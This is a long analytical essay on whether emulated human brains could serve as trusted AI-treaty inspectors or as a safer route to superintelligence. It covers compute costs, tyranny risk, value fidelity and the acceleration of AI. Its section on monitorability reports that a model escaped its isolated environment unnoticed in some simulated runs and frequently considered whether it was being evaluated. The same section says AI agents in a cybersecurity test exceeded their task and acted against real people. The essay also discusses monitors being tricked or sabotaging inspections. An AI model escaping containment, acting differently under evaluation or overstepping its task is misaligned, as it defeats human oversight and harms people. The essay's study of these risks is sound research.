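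The strongest objection to Shulman's economic argument concerns contracts. An emulated worker could agree, before being created, to end its life when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Employers would then get most of the benefits of deletion without needing workers who share their values. A society of copies would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated copies from stealing from one another, and applying the same rules within a group of copies would take little extra effort.

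However, contracts need a court to enforce them, and no court can compel a nuclear power. So Hanson's alternative is weakest for treaties between nuclear powers, which is also where trusted inspectors would be most useful.

Hanson concludes that emulation might produce somewhat larger organisations, but sees nothing in the paper to show that they would grow to include the whole world. That is a good reason to doubt that a singleton would form by itself, but it does not rule out an inspectorate made up of a few hundred copies of two people. Hanson also accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little more easily.

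### How many guards could there be?

Shulman suggests that a government could run one copy for every resident. Extending this to 8.2 billion people, at 20,000 H100 chips per emulated monitor, would take

8.2 × 10⁹ × 20,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total was roughly tripling each year. At that rate it would reach 60 million by the end of 2026, somewhat more than the 40 million forecast used in the earlier estimates of how many people the world could emulate. Each emulation would have to take about 2.7 million times fewer chips for all 60 million to run a monitor for everybody, and 270 million times fewer for 1% of them to do it.

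Electricity is just as big an obstacle. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, the monitors would use 110,000 terawatts, nearly two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each monitor ran at five times human speed and divided its time among five people, the total would fall by a factor of five. If distillation made it possible to run an emulated person on a single H100, the world would still need about 140 times as many chips as it had at the end of 2026.

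Enforcing a ban would not require watching everybody, at least at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. The table is based on 10,000 researchers and, for illustration, 50 organisations with two emulated auditors each.

| Who is under watch | Emulated monitors | H100s needed | Compared with 60 million |
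|---|---|---|---|
| 50 AI organisations | 100 | 2 million | 3% |
| 10,000 researchers, one monitor each | 10,000 | 200 million | 3.3 times |
| Everyone on Earth | 8.2 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 million times |

Running a hundred auditors would be possible but would cost about $35 billion a year. For 1% of the world's chips to be enough to watch the researchers, emulation would have to need less than 1/300 as much computing power.

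The number of people to watch could grow as the ban went on. The draft treaty forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, but better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, one H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better algorithms.

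Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising such research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, reducing the number of chips needed from 16 to one would take 25 to 250 years. A breakthrough could shorten this considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

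Eventually, inspectors might have to worry about ordinary home computers. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that somebody would evade the ban. They think holding AI back permanently would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which they don't want. They would rather use the time to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology. So one monitor per resident would become useful mainly after a ban had lasted so long that even its supporters would want another way out.

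### Could people or AI do the job?

Most of the early work would be inspecting known companies and searching for hidden projects. Scher describes 28 methods, many with precedents. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, although no country has used that power. At $400,000 a year each, 50,000 human inspectors, or five for every researcher in the table, would cost $20 billion a year, which is much less than the hundred emulated auditors would cost.

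Emulated inspectors would be little help with what Scher considers the hardest problem, secret data centres, because they can't inspect a site that nobody has found. About half of the new algorithmic ideas in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A cluster that small is practically undetectable. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find such projects.

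The technology that makes an inspector reliable would also make a violator's staff loyal, and whistleblowing would become less effective. The treaty organisation could offer a human engineer money, or asylum for the whole family, but a secret project could staff itself with copies that had already refused both in tests. If operators deleted the copies every week, no copy would remember enough to give evidence years later.

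AI monitors could do much of the inspection at known sites. In Scher's proposal, software reads a company's code and research records and reports only apparent violations, so human inspectors never see the trade secrets. The hardware needed for one emulated inspector could run more than a thousand current AI models. Operators can start every AI monitor from the same file and erase its memory afterwards, so AI monitors also have the feature that makes emulated inspectors unusual. As early as 2010, in the talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument about superorganisms to any software that can replace human workers.

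*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how long institutions run by AGI could last, develops the same methods further. When a decision is difficult, the institution starts several fresh copies of a trusted system, describes the situation to them in different ways and lets them debate it. It can also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. If five reviewers each miss a violation 10% of the time, the majority misses it less than 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they are copies with the same blind spot. Shulman's mixed teams have an advantage here, because their members are copied from at least two different people.

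AI monitors have their own weaknesses. Scher warns that a violator might trick them with specially written code, that the monitors themselves might sabotage the inspections, and that outsiders would struggle to confirm that every required check took place. If a government trusted emulated inspectors, it might prefer them at a few extremely secret sites where it would not trust AI or admit a person who could remember the visit.

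### Who stops the guards from building AI?

Every emulated inspector needs a data centre that could also train AI. Twenty thousand H100s are 1,250 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. If the operators switched them from emulation to AI training, and they ran at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would take

10²⁴ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 125,000 seconds, or about a day and a half,

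to reach 10²⁴ operations, the total above which the treaty bans a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for restricting AI, and one of them would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations per second. A single emulated person's hardware has a peak speed of twice that.

Shulman's safeguard is to have the guards watch each other as well as everybody else. Mixed teams and resets should work well against a single guard who changes sides, but they offer much less protection against the governments that own the hardware and keep the saved files. If those governments agreed to break the ban together, they could stop the inspections and use the guards' data centres to build a superintelligence. They could also delete any guard who objected and run copies of a more obedient one.

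### A liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny

Shulman acknowledges that the same guards could "enforce a liberal democratic constitution" or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Shulman cites, has studied why totalitarian governments have not lasted. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, foreign armies defeated some, and others softened under new leaders. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is therefore anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

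Emulation could contribute to both. A ruler who uploaded could stay in power indefinitely, or be restored from an earlier copy if their views began to soften. Under a singleton, no foreign enemy could defeat the regime, and citizens would have no freer neighbours to envy. Dictators also depend on soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot. Replacing them with copies tested for obedience could remove that risk.

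In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes might bring about a worse one. Bostrom is more favourable to singletons but agrees that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", and that it might be stable forever.

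Scher and colleagues reply that the greater danger of tyranny comes from having no ban, because between one and ten people might then control the first superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of a ban, but not of emulated guards. Human inspectors could enforce the same ban, and they can resign, talk to journalists or disobey an unlawful order.

Emulated guards are therefore worth adding only if the safety they add to the ban outweighs the added risk of tyranny. Suppose a collapse of the ban would carry a 50% chance of extinction, and the guards raise the ban's chance of lasting long enough by ten percentage points. They would then reduce the risk of extinction by five points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a five-point increase in the chance of tyranny, as large as Caplan's entire estimate, would cancel that benefit.

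A democracy could also use the guards' stability, but with more difficulty. Its guards must be loyal to a procedure instead of a ruler, because voters have to be able to change the law and remove the government. While a tyrant's guards need only recognise the tyrant, a democracy's guards would have to decide whether an election was fair or an emergency was real, possibly in circumstances that nobody imagined when technicians saved the file.

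Governments could limit the danger by using few guards, drawing them from rival countries, and letting biological citizens cut off their power. Governments would have to adopt these limits while emulation was still expensive, because one that already had millions of loyal guards would have little reason to accept them.

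## Would an emulated person be safer than a designed AI?

A perfect copy of a decent person would start out with motives that people understand better than those of any designed AI. The first emulations probably won't be perfect, though, and small errors in how they learn could change their characters within weeks. Even a perfect copy might not stay decent while running at several times normal speed with power over everyone else's AI research, since nobody has ever lived that way.

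The case for emulation as a safe kind of AGI rests on four premises:

1. A faithful emulation has human values without anyone having to specify them.
2. The emulation is faithful enough for those values to survive.
3. The person stays trustworthy when copied, sped up, isolated and powerful.
4. The result is more trustworthy than the AI available at the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the volunteer's values have a 90% chance of being good enough, the emulation has an 80% chance of preserving them, and the person then has an 80% chance of staying trustworthy. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, so the emulated person is safer only if the designed AI has less than a 58% chance of being trustworthy. If the last two chances are each only 50%, the threshold drops to 22.5%.

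### Values that nobody has to write down

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, which is one reason AI designed from scratch is hard to align. A brain scan avoids this problem by copying whatever produces a person's kindness or sense of fairness, even if no scientist understands how it works. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of the three pathways to AGI. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth concluded that emulation is probably the safest, especially if the people copied are unusually moral.

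Sceptics reply that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. This is a good argument against emulating someone just to study their values. But an AI could know what people value without caring about it, as a fraudster may with a victim. A faithful emulation would have the original person's motives as well as their knowledge.

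An emulation would have one person's motives. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) raises the question of whether human values form a consistent whole or conflict between individuals and cultures. If they conflict, copying one person favors that person's values over other people's. This matters little if the emulation is a treaty inspector, because the treaty specifies what to look for, but it matters a great deal if the emulation might become the most powerful mind in the world.

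Some values may be common to nearly everyone. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a proposal by Sarma and Hay, who think human values depend largely on brain circuits that all mammals share. They suggest starting a machine-learning system with these mammalian values and letting it infer the rest from human behaviour. If that worked, developers could get part of the benefit of emulation without a fatal brain scan, but they would again rely on the system to infer the remaining values correctly.

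### How accurate is accurate enough?

People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, so fast signalling between neurons seems to tolerate a lot of damage. Learning and mood are more delicate. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form new memories, and a bad night's sleep makes it harder for people to remember what they learned the day before. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT may even affect how a person thinks, although the effect is small and studies disagree about it.

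The sceptical 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition uses this evidence to argue that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". That is possible, but most people who take antidepressants or sleep badly keep their principles. Emulation errors with effects no larger than these might be acceptable in a researcher whose colleagues check the work.

Errors in plasticity are more worrying because they accumulate. In the real brain, a synapse might strengthen and weaken by equal amounts, so its average strength stays the same. If a slight error in the emulation's plasticity rules makes the emulated synapse strengthen by 0.1% per waking hour, after *t* waking hours it is 1.001ᵗ times as strong as it should be.

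| Subjective time | Waking hours | Strength compared with the real brain |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 8 | 1.01 times |
| One day | 16 | 1.02 times |
| One week | 112 | 1.12 times |
| One month | 480 | 1.6 times |
| Three months | 1,440 | 4.2 times |

Real brains have mechanisms that pull synapses back towards a normal range, and a good emulation would include them. But these mechanisms are plasticity rules too, and researchers could get them wrong.

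Nobody has run such an emulation, so we can only guess at the symptoms. If synapses strengthened too easily, a passing worry about a colleague might become a fixed suspicion. If they weakened too easily, the person might forget recent events, including why they had agreed to restrictions on their work. An error in learning from reward might resemble addiction. A day of interviews would probably miss all of these, but at five times human speed a subjective month passes in six days.

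The brain's resilience may not help an emulation much, because it evolved to cope with ageing, injury and other problems that animals face. Animal brains never had to cope with rounding errors, or with an engineer deleting their weakest synapses to save memory.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Because nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, a project might leave the unknown learning rules adjustable and train the model until it performs well. The 2026 essay opposing emulation research objects that many learning rules would make a mind competent, but few would make it learn as the person being emulated does. Training for performance will therefore tend to find rules that are useful but not human. In the essay's example, a system closely resembles a person for 30 seconds, then becomes more alien as its learning rules take effect.

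Training the model to imitate the person would help only partly. Language models imitate human writing very well without working the way people do, and they can behave quite differently from people in unfamiliar situations. An emulation trained on a person's recorded behaviour could have the same weakness.

The objection is much weaker if the project applies machine learning only to individual neurons. It could train a model to predict how a cultured neuron changes after a known stimulus, then test it on neurons the model has not seen. The result would be inexact, but it would still approximate something human. A cautious project would rule out any training that rewards the whole emulation for being useful, although it would be under pressure to relax that rule if the accurate version didn't work.

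A brain can work well without much ordinary concern for others. Some people with psychopathic traits, for example, are intelligent and hold down demanding jobs. A project could accidentally produce an emulation like this and not notice, because it would pass every test of ability. This is a reason to doubt the argument of some early defenders of emulation, who thought the danger was small. They argued that AI designers can trade safety for speed, whereas success in emulation is nearly all-or-nothing, so an emulation that works at all should have roughly the right motives.

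Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic mind rather than a copy of a particular person. If so, this kind of mistake would be even harder to notice, because there would be no original whose friends could say whether the copy seemed like the same person.

### What speed, isolation and power might do

*AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that even an accurate emulation may be less moral than the original, because its abilities and environment are different. Some of these differences are modest at realistic speeds. To someone running five times faster than normal, a friend who speaks 150 words a minute would seem to speak 30, which is tedious but bearable. At a thousand times human speed, a one-minute answer would seem to take nearly 17 hours, and the emulated person could have real conversations only with other emulated people.

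The power an emulated person could gain is the greater concern. People are fairly safe to one another partly because none is vastly more powerful than the rest. In one online debate, a critic of uploading argued that even the nicest person, if run for millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities, could destroy humanity by accident, perhaps through a physics experiment. A supporter replied that such a person would also be far better at foreseeing mistakes.

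Who is right depends on how quickly people become more careful as their abilities grow. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake starts at 1 in 10,000 per subjective year. If it never falls, disaster is almost certain within a million years. If it halves every century, the total risk over all future time is only about 1.4%. A researcher who lives 20 subjective years during a four-year project faces a risk of about 0.2% in either case. The critic's argument therefore applies mainly to an enhanced ruler, and hardly at all to an ordinary emulated researcher.

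A project could reduce the danger by choosing the right person. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) think that emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, and compare choosing the person to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". They want a happy volunteer who dislikes conflict and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. Candidates would be 21 to 65 and would train for a long period, as NASA's first astronauts did, so that the team could get to know them and they would have time to change their minds. The project's staff and their families could not volunteer, because they might feel pressured to.

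These criteria would be sensible for choosing a kind neighbour, but some of them suit this job badly. An inspector who dislikes conflict may hesitate to accuse a government of cheating. Feygin and colleagues use a classification of values in which benevolence means concern for people one often meets, but an isolated copy might meet hardly anyone. The criteria also favour people who seek stimulation and independence, and a guard who starts the same shift again and again would get neither. The largest gap is that a candidate's past shows how they behaved with ordinary power, and the people keenest to volunteer may want more power than that.

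Emulation allows tests that nobody could run on a biological candidate. Under Shulman's scheme, testers would give copies of a particular person an apparent chance to seize control, see how they react, and then restart them from a saved state. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that digital error correction can preserve the saved file almost perfectly, so the version that passed the tests would still be available centuries later.

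A volunteer who has agreed to this scheme will suspect that any temptation is a test. That suspicion may keep them honest, but it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good character. Resetting the emulation can't fully solve the problem either, because a researcher needs to remember last month's results and someone becoming superintelligent has to change.

### Is AI easier to trust?

The sceptical essay questions whether people are more trustworthy than AI. It argues that engineers can inspect a language model far more easily than a brain, and that by the time emulation works they will have spent much more effort on aligning and testing AI. Recent evidence weakens the argument about inspection.

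The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common monitoring method is to have one AI read another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, that such methods were likely to become less effective. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

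A Chinese news report on these results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models tested had solved only problems that would take six minutes. In a simulation with weak defences, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape its isolated environment in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning.

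In 96% of runs of another test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence about an AI, just as it is for an emulated volunteer. There have also been real incidents, including one described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AI agents in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

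AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved." The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behaviour is difficult to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend towards harder-to-monitor systems will reverse by itself.

This evidence counts against trusting AI, but it doesn't show that an emulated person would be easier to monitor. People can plan without writing anything down, so an emulated person would have from the first day the ability that worries AISI in the newest models.

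| | Emulated person | Current AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of motives | A scanned brain that nobody fully understands | Training whose effects nobody fully understands |
| Past behaviour | Decades as an ordinary human | Many tests and conversations, over a much shorter period |
| Written reasoning | Only what the person chooses to write | Often available, but becoming less informative |
| Internal state | Every synapse is visible but hard to interpret | Every number is visible and partly interpretable |
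| Correction | Persuasion, a reset or brain editing | Retraining |

An emulated person's main advantage is that we have long experience with human motives. If the emulation is accurate and the volunteer is well chosen, people might reasonably worry less about what it thinks in private. If either condition fails, the emulated person is about as opaque as an AI and harder to correct.

If AGI arrives first and is used to work out the functional model and process the scan, the emulation can be no more trustworthy than that AGI unless people can check its work. A hostile AGI could hide a loyalty to itself among the emulation's 170 trillion synapses, and no human team could inspect them all. A government that trusts an AGI enough to let it build the emulation has already accepted much of the risk that the emulation is supposed to remove.

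This problem disappears if governments freeze AI at its 2026 level and human scientists do most of the work. Emulated people would then compete with 2026 AI that researchers had spent two decades learning to understand, which might make it much safer than it is now.

### Enhancing a person into a superintelligence

The most ambitious plan is to make an emulated person more intelligent step by step, until they can stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. The early steps would add only speed, copies and better software tools, without changing the brain itself. Later steps might enlarge working memory or add neurons to the cortex. To become superintelligent, the person would probably have to redesign how they learn.

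Supporters accept the danger to the person's values because they expect unaligned AI to kill everyone otherwise. The more likely that is, the more risk they should accept. The table shows how many steps the person can take before the plan becomes riskier than letting AI development go ahead, assuming that each step has the same chance of preserving the person's values and that losing them would be as bad as extinction.

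| Risk of extinction from AI otherwise | Each step is 95% safe | Each step is 99% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 steps | 229 steps |
| 50% | 13 steps | 68 steps |
| 20% | 4 steps | 22 steps |

Someone nearly certain that AI would be fatal can therefore accept a long series of risky changes. But the plan only works during a moratorium, when the world also has the third option of continuing to wait.

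If the moratorium has a 3% chance of collapsing each year and a collapse carries a 90% risk of extinction, waiting another 22 years carries a 44% risk of extinction. If enhancement takes twenty steps and each is 95% safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes wrong. If each step is 99% safe, that chance falls to 18%. On these numbers, enhancement is better than a long wait only if each step is very safe.

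Critics doubt that anyone could reach 99%. The sceptical essay argues that if small biochemical changes already alter personality, making someone much more intelligent will alter it more. The effects would probably be harder to interpret than in an AI whose architecture engineers chose. The brain's parts evolved together, and a change that improves memory might also affect fear or attachment.

The critics seem right about the later steps, but their comparison is less convincing for the early ones. Engineers choose an AI's architecture but do not fully understand the trained model, and an emulated person's initial motives are probably closer than an AI's to what people want. Each alteration to the person shifts the balance towards AI, because it makes their human past a poorer guide to what they will do next.

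A more modest plan would make several emulated people somewhat more intelligent, stop there, and have them work out how to align a de novo AI. This needs fewer steps, and it resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of using a moratorium to produce more capable human researchers. But everyone able to enhance an emulation would have to stop at the same point, so some supporters would restrict the technology to a tightly regulated project or a monopoly.

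### How to check each step

Copying makes some useful checks possible. For each enhancement, a project could:

1. Save the person's current state and change only one thing in a copy.
2. Give the old and new versions the same moral dilemmas and practical decisions, and have them debate any disagreement.
3. Offer the new version apparent chances to deceive its supervisors or escape.
4. Run it for a subjective year to look for slow changes in character.
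5. Continue only if the old version, biological reviewers and emulations of other people all approve.

Enhancing several people together, in small steps, would help keep any one of them from gaining a decisive lead. The project would also have reviewers who had different blind spots and could follow arguments too difficult for unenhanced people. But if they all received the same enhancement, they might all acquire the same flaw.

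The tests would be slow and expensive. To be 95% confident that a step goes wrong less than 1% of the time, the project would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Running 300 emulations would take six million H100s, or 15% of the 40 million forecast for the end of 2026 in the sceptical essay. Testing each step for one subjective year would take 2.4 months at five times human speed and cost about $21 billion for all 300 emulations. Twenty steps would take four years and cost $420 billion, even if every step succeeded at the first attempt. To reach that level of confidence, the project would also need to enhance many different people, because 300 copies of one person are not independent trials.

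Judging the results would also get harder. A more intelligent person should sometimes disagree with their former self, as adults disagree with the children they used to be. If the enhanced version decides that a safeguard is unnecessary, reviewers have to work out whether it has noticed something they missed or has stopped caring about the danger. AI researchers face the same problem when they supervise a system more capable than they are.

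The final step can't be tested in advance, because the emulated person must become powerful enough to stop every government and company from building a rival. A simulated world might show how they would use that power, but by then they would be more intelligent than its builders and would probably realise they were in a simulation.

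## Does research toward emulation speed up AI?

At current funding, research toward emulation probably brings AGI forward by only a few days. A programme large enough to emulate a person might bring it forward by months or even years, because the project would have to reproduce how brains learn before it could copy anyone, and AI developers could use the same methods. This danger would be greatest during a moratorium, when emulated people would also be most useful.

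### Shared ingredients

Eth compares what the three paths to AGI need.

| Path | Hardware | Knowledge | Special tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Enough to run its algorithms | AI research | None |
| Neuromorphic AI | Enough to run its algorithms | General principles of how the brain computes | Helpful but perhaps unnecessary |
| Whole brain emulation | More, to simulate the brain's details | Detailed behaviour of neurons and synapses | Tiny probes that record inside living tissue |

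Faster chips help emulation, neuromorphic AI and other kinds of AI. Better brain imaging and computational neuroscience help both emulation and neuromorphic AI, but neuromorphic AI needs less of them. If its developers don't understand some part of the brain, they can substitute an ordinary algorithm that does the same job. An emulation project can't do this freely, because the substitute might not behave as the emulated person's brain would.

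Eth thinks that a graph of safety against similarity to the brain would look like a J. As AI becomes more brain-like, it gets messier and harder to align with chosen values, so safety falls. Very close to a real brain, safety rises above where it started, because a faithful copy already has human values. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve, so a project that aims for emulation and stops early could produce something more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or AI that is unlike the brain.

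The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. Eth drew it in 2017, before language models had learned so much about people from human writing. That learning may have made de novo AI safer than the curve suggests, which would make the detour through neuromorphic AI look even worse.

### What the 2011 workshop concluded

In Salamon's informal poll of 2009, most participants expected emulation to make AGI safer. Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit were less favourable. According to its report, which MIRI published under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation. The probability quoted second-hand is 85%. This is best read as comparing neuromorphic AI with emulation alone, because participants separately considered the case where de novo AI came first, and put the chance of a good outcome in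 that case at roughly 14%.

Taken together, the two numbers show how safe emulation would have to be. Suppose a push for emulation has a 15% chance of producing it and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI. Let *w* be the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first and *n* the chance if neuromorphic AI does. The push is better than de novo AI when

0.15*w* + 0.85*n* > 0.14.

If neuromorphic AI is half as likely as de novo AI to turn out well, *n* is 7% and *w* has to exceed 54%. If neuromorphic AI always ends badly, *w* has to exceed 93%.

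The workshop participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate work on emulation, mainly because they thought it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The institute accepted that the same reasoning counts against accelerating de novo AI. According to the report, there were "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation", so the percentages only show what one group believed.

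One reader objected that simulated neurons are no closer to an AI than transistors are, since someone still has to work out how to connect them. The reply was that evolution has already built intelligence out of neurons, which gives developers an example to imitate, and that developers could simulate the brain's simpler parts before the whole. This is a good reason to expect neuromorphic AI before emulation, but it is weak evidence about whether neuromorphic AI will beat de novo AI, which has improved greatly since 2011 with hardly any help from brain research.

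### The harm comes first

The 2026 essay opposing emulation research extends the workshop's worry to almost any project that makes serious progress:

1. A true human emulation would be very helpful, but nobody can get there in one step.
2. Some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others, so researchers will succeed with the easy parts years before the hard ones.
3. Some of those partial brain emulations will contain what makes human brains so capable.
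4. AI developers will train and combine them into systems that are powerful without being human.
5. Most projects will stall before they finish, so the world gets the harm without the benefit.

The essay places the harmful stage anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way to emulation. If a project at that stage has a one-in-ten chance of finishing, and its partial results do harm either way, the project is worthwhile only if a finished emulation would do at least ten times as much good as the partial results do harm.

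A supporter of emulation replied that a sensible project would start with flies, mice and small primates, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The essay's author answered that another group could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. A responsible project would test on animals first because that is the best protection against a botched human scan, but each successful test also produces a working cortex that somebody could steal or rebuild.

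The supporter also pointed out that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without this research. In the strongest part of the case, the author answers that the plan to enhance an emulated person into a superintelligence depends on a human brain being able to do something important that the companies' AI can't. If it can, that ability will be running on a computer before the emulation is complete, and AI developers can use it. Otherwise, the emulated person has no advantage over AI.

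This dilemma doesn't apply to every plan. Governments might want an emulated treaty inspector because they trust a particular person, even if that person's brain has no ability that AI lacks. And people might accept a longer wait for superintelligence because they believe in brain preservation, which at first requires no partial emulation.

### Could a project keep the benefits to itself?

One suggestion is to do all the work in one secret project and publish nothing until it is finished. The essay calls this somewhat implausible. The field is so small that a large project would have to hire many of its specialists, and outsiders would notice. Staff would leave and take their methods with them. Even a rumour of success would help rivals by showing that the problem was solvable. Secrecy would be easier to keep for the year or two that emulation might take with AGI's help than for the decades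 it would take without it.

Another suggestion is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. At a 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene tentatively concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, gives a plausible reason. Emulation depends on reproducing what individual neurons do and need not explain the algorithms they carry out together. But Koene had opened the workshop by warning that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight behind superintelligent AI.

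An emulation project would have to learn which details of the brain it could leave out, because no computer could simulate every atom. If a computer could, and a scanner could record every atom, it would be possible in principle to copy a brain without knowing how it worked. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* and in later discussion, defends one kind of brain research but agrees that copying without understanding is impractical. Byrnes notes that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating the individual transistors of a chip.

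The comparison is a little unfair to emulation, since a model with a few compartments per neuron might run on 20,000 chips. Building that model still requires accurate rules for how neurons learn. A project could fit those rules by machine learning without understanding them, much as engineers can read every number in a language model but have no theory of its intelligence. But AI developers wouldn't need a theory either, because anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex and train it.

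Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn raised a related problem at the 2019 workshop. There may be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human, and giving up some humanity might bring an advantage. If so, competitors would have a reason to stop short of a faithful copy even if they knew how to make one.

The remaining suggestion is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out plasticity. This would avoid giving AI developers the brain's learning rules, but the emulation would soon become inaccurate. The essay argues that an emulated human who stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as the language models companies already have.

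Supporters have looked for ways to use such short-lived copies. A project could start thousands of them from the same saved state, give each a small piece of a problem and have them pass notes to one another. The essay's author doubts that this would work with copies that last two minutes, or even 30, because they couldn't absorb enough to tell good work from bad, but finds it somewhat plausible with copies that last five to ten hours and thinks a month would probably be enough. Another participant gave copies that last six months a better than 20% chance of saving the world within five years.

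These are guesses, but they all require emulations that remember what they have just learned. Handing work from one copy to the next would also be expensive. A copy that runs at human speed for ten hours and spends eight of them reading its predecessors' notes does two hours of new work for $400,000. The project could save money by duplicating the copy after it has read the notes, as long as all the duplicates needed the same notes.

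### Flourish

The essay cites Flourish, a start-up trying to build neuromorphic AI, as its evidence that AI developers want partial results. Press reports support the essay's description. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that the company was in talks with investors. In June, SiliconANGLE reported that it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to Wired. Other investors included Lux Capital and Alphabet's venture fund, GV.

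The essay also describes Flourish's aim accurately. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a summary of Wired's article, describes a long-term bet that neuroscientists and AI researchers can find that algorithm together and build systems that never stop learning. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish uses connectomics to design AI architectures and is not building new chips. The essay mentions a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and similar funding.

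Flourish shows that well-funded people would use a working model of cortex if they could get one, but not that the brain has a single core algorithm or that such an algorithm would improve on current AI. Investors fund many long shots, and Flourish's main selling point is lower power consumption, which could make AI cheaper without making it more intelligent.

Its existence also weakens the case against emulation research in one respect. Emulation projects receive perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, so if the algorithm can be found, Flourish may well find it first. The essay accepts that racing to complete an emulation could then make sense, since the most dangerous knowledge would already be out. But it warns that until then, an unusually insightful emulation team could still speed up AI.

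### Drives and learning

Byrnes agrees that projects aiming at full emulation are probably harmful, but thinks that mapping the brain's wiring could help alignment more than it helps AI capabilities. His argument depends on a distinction between two parts of the brain.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. AI developers would want this algorithm, and Byrnes hopes that nobody works it out soon. Innate drives such as loneliness and compassion come from other circuits, many of them deep in the brain, which Byrnes calls the "Steering Subsystem". It consists of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a different job. By understanding these groups, engineers might learn how to build an AI that cares about people.

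Neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete wiring map would show which groups are worth studying first, though it would not explain what each one does.

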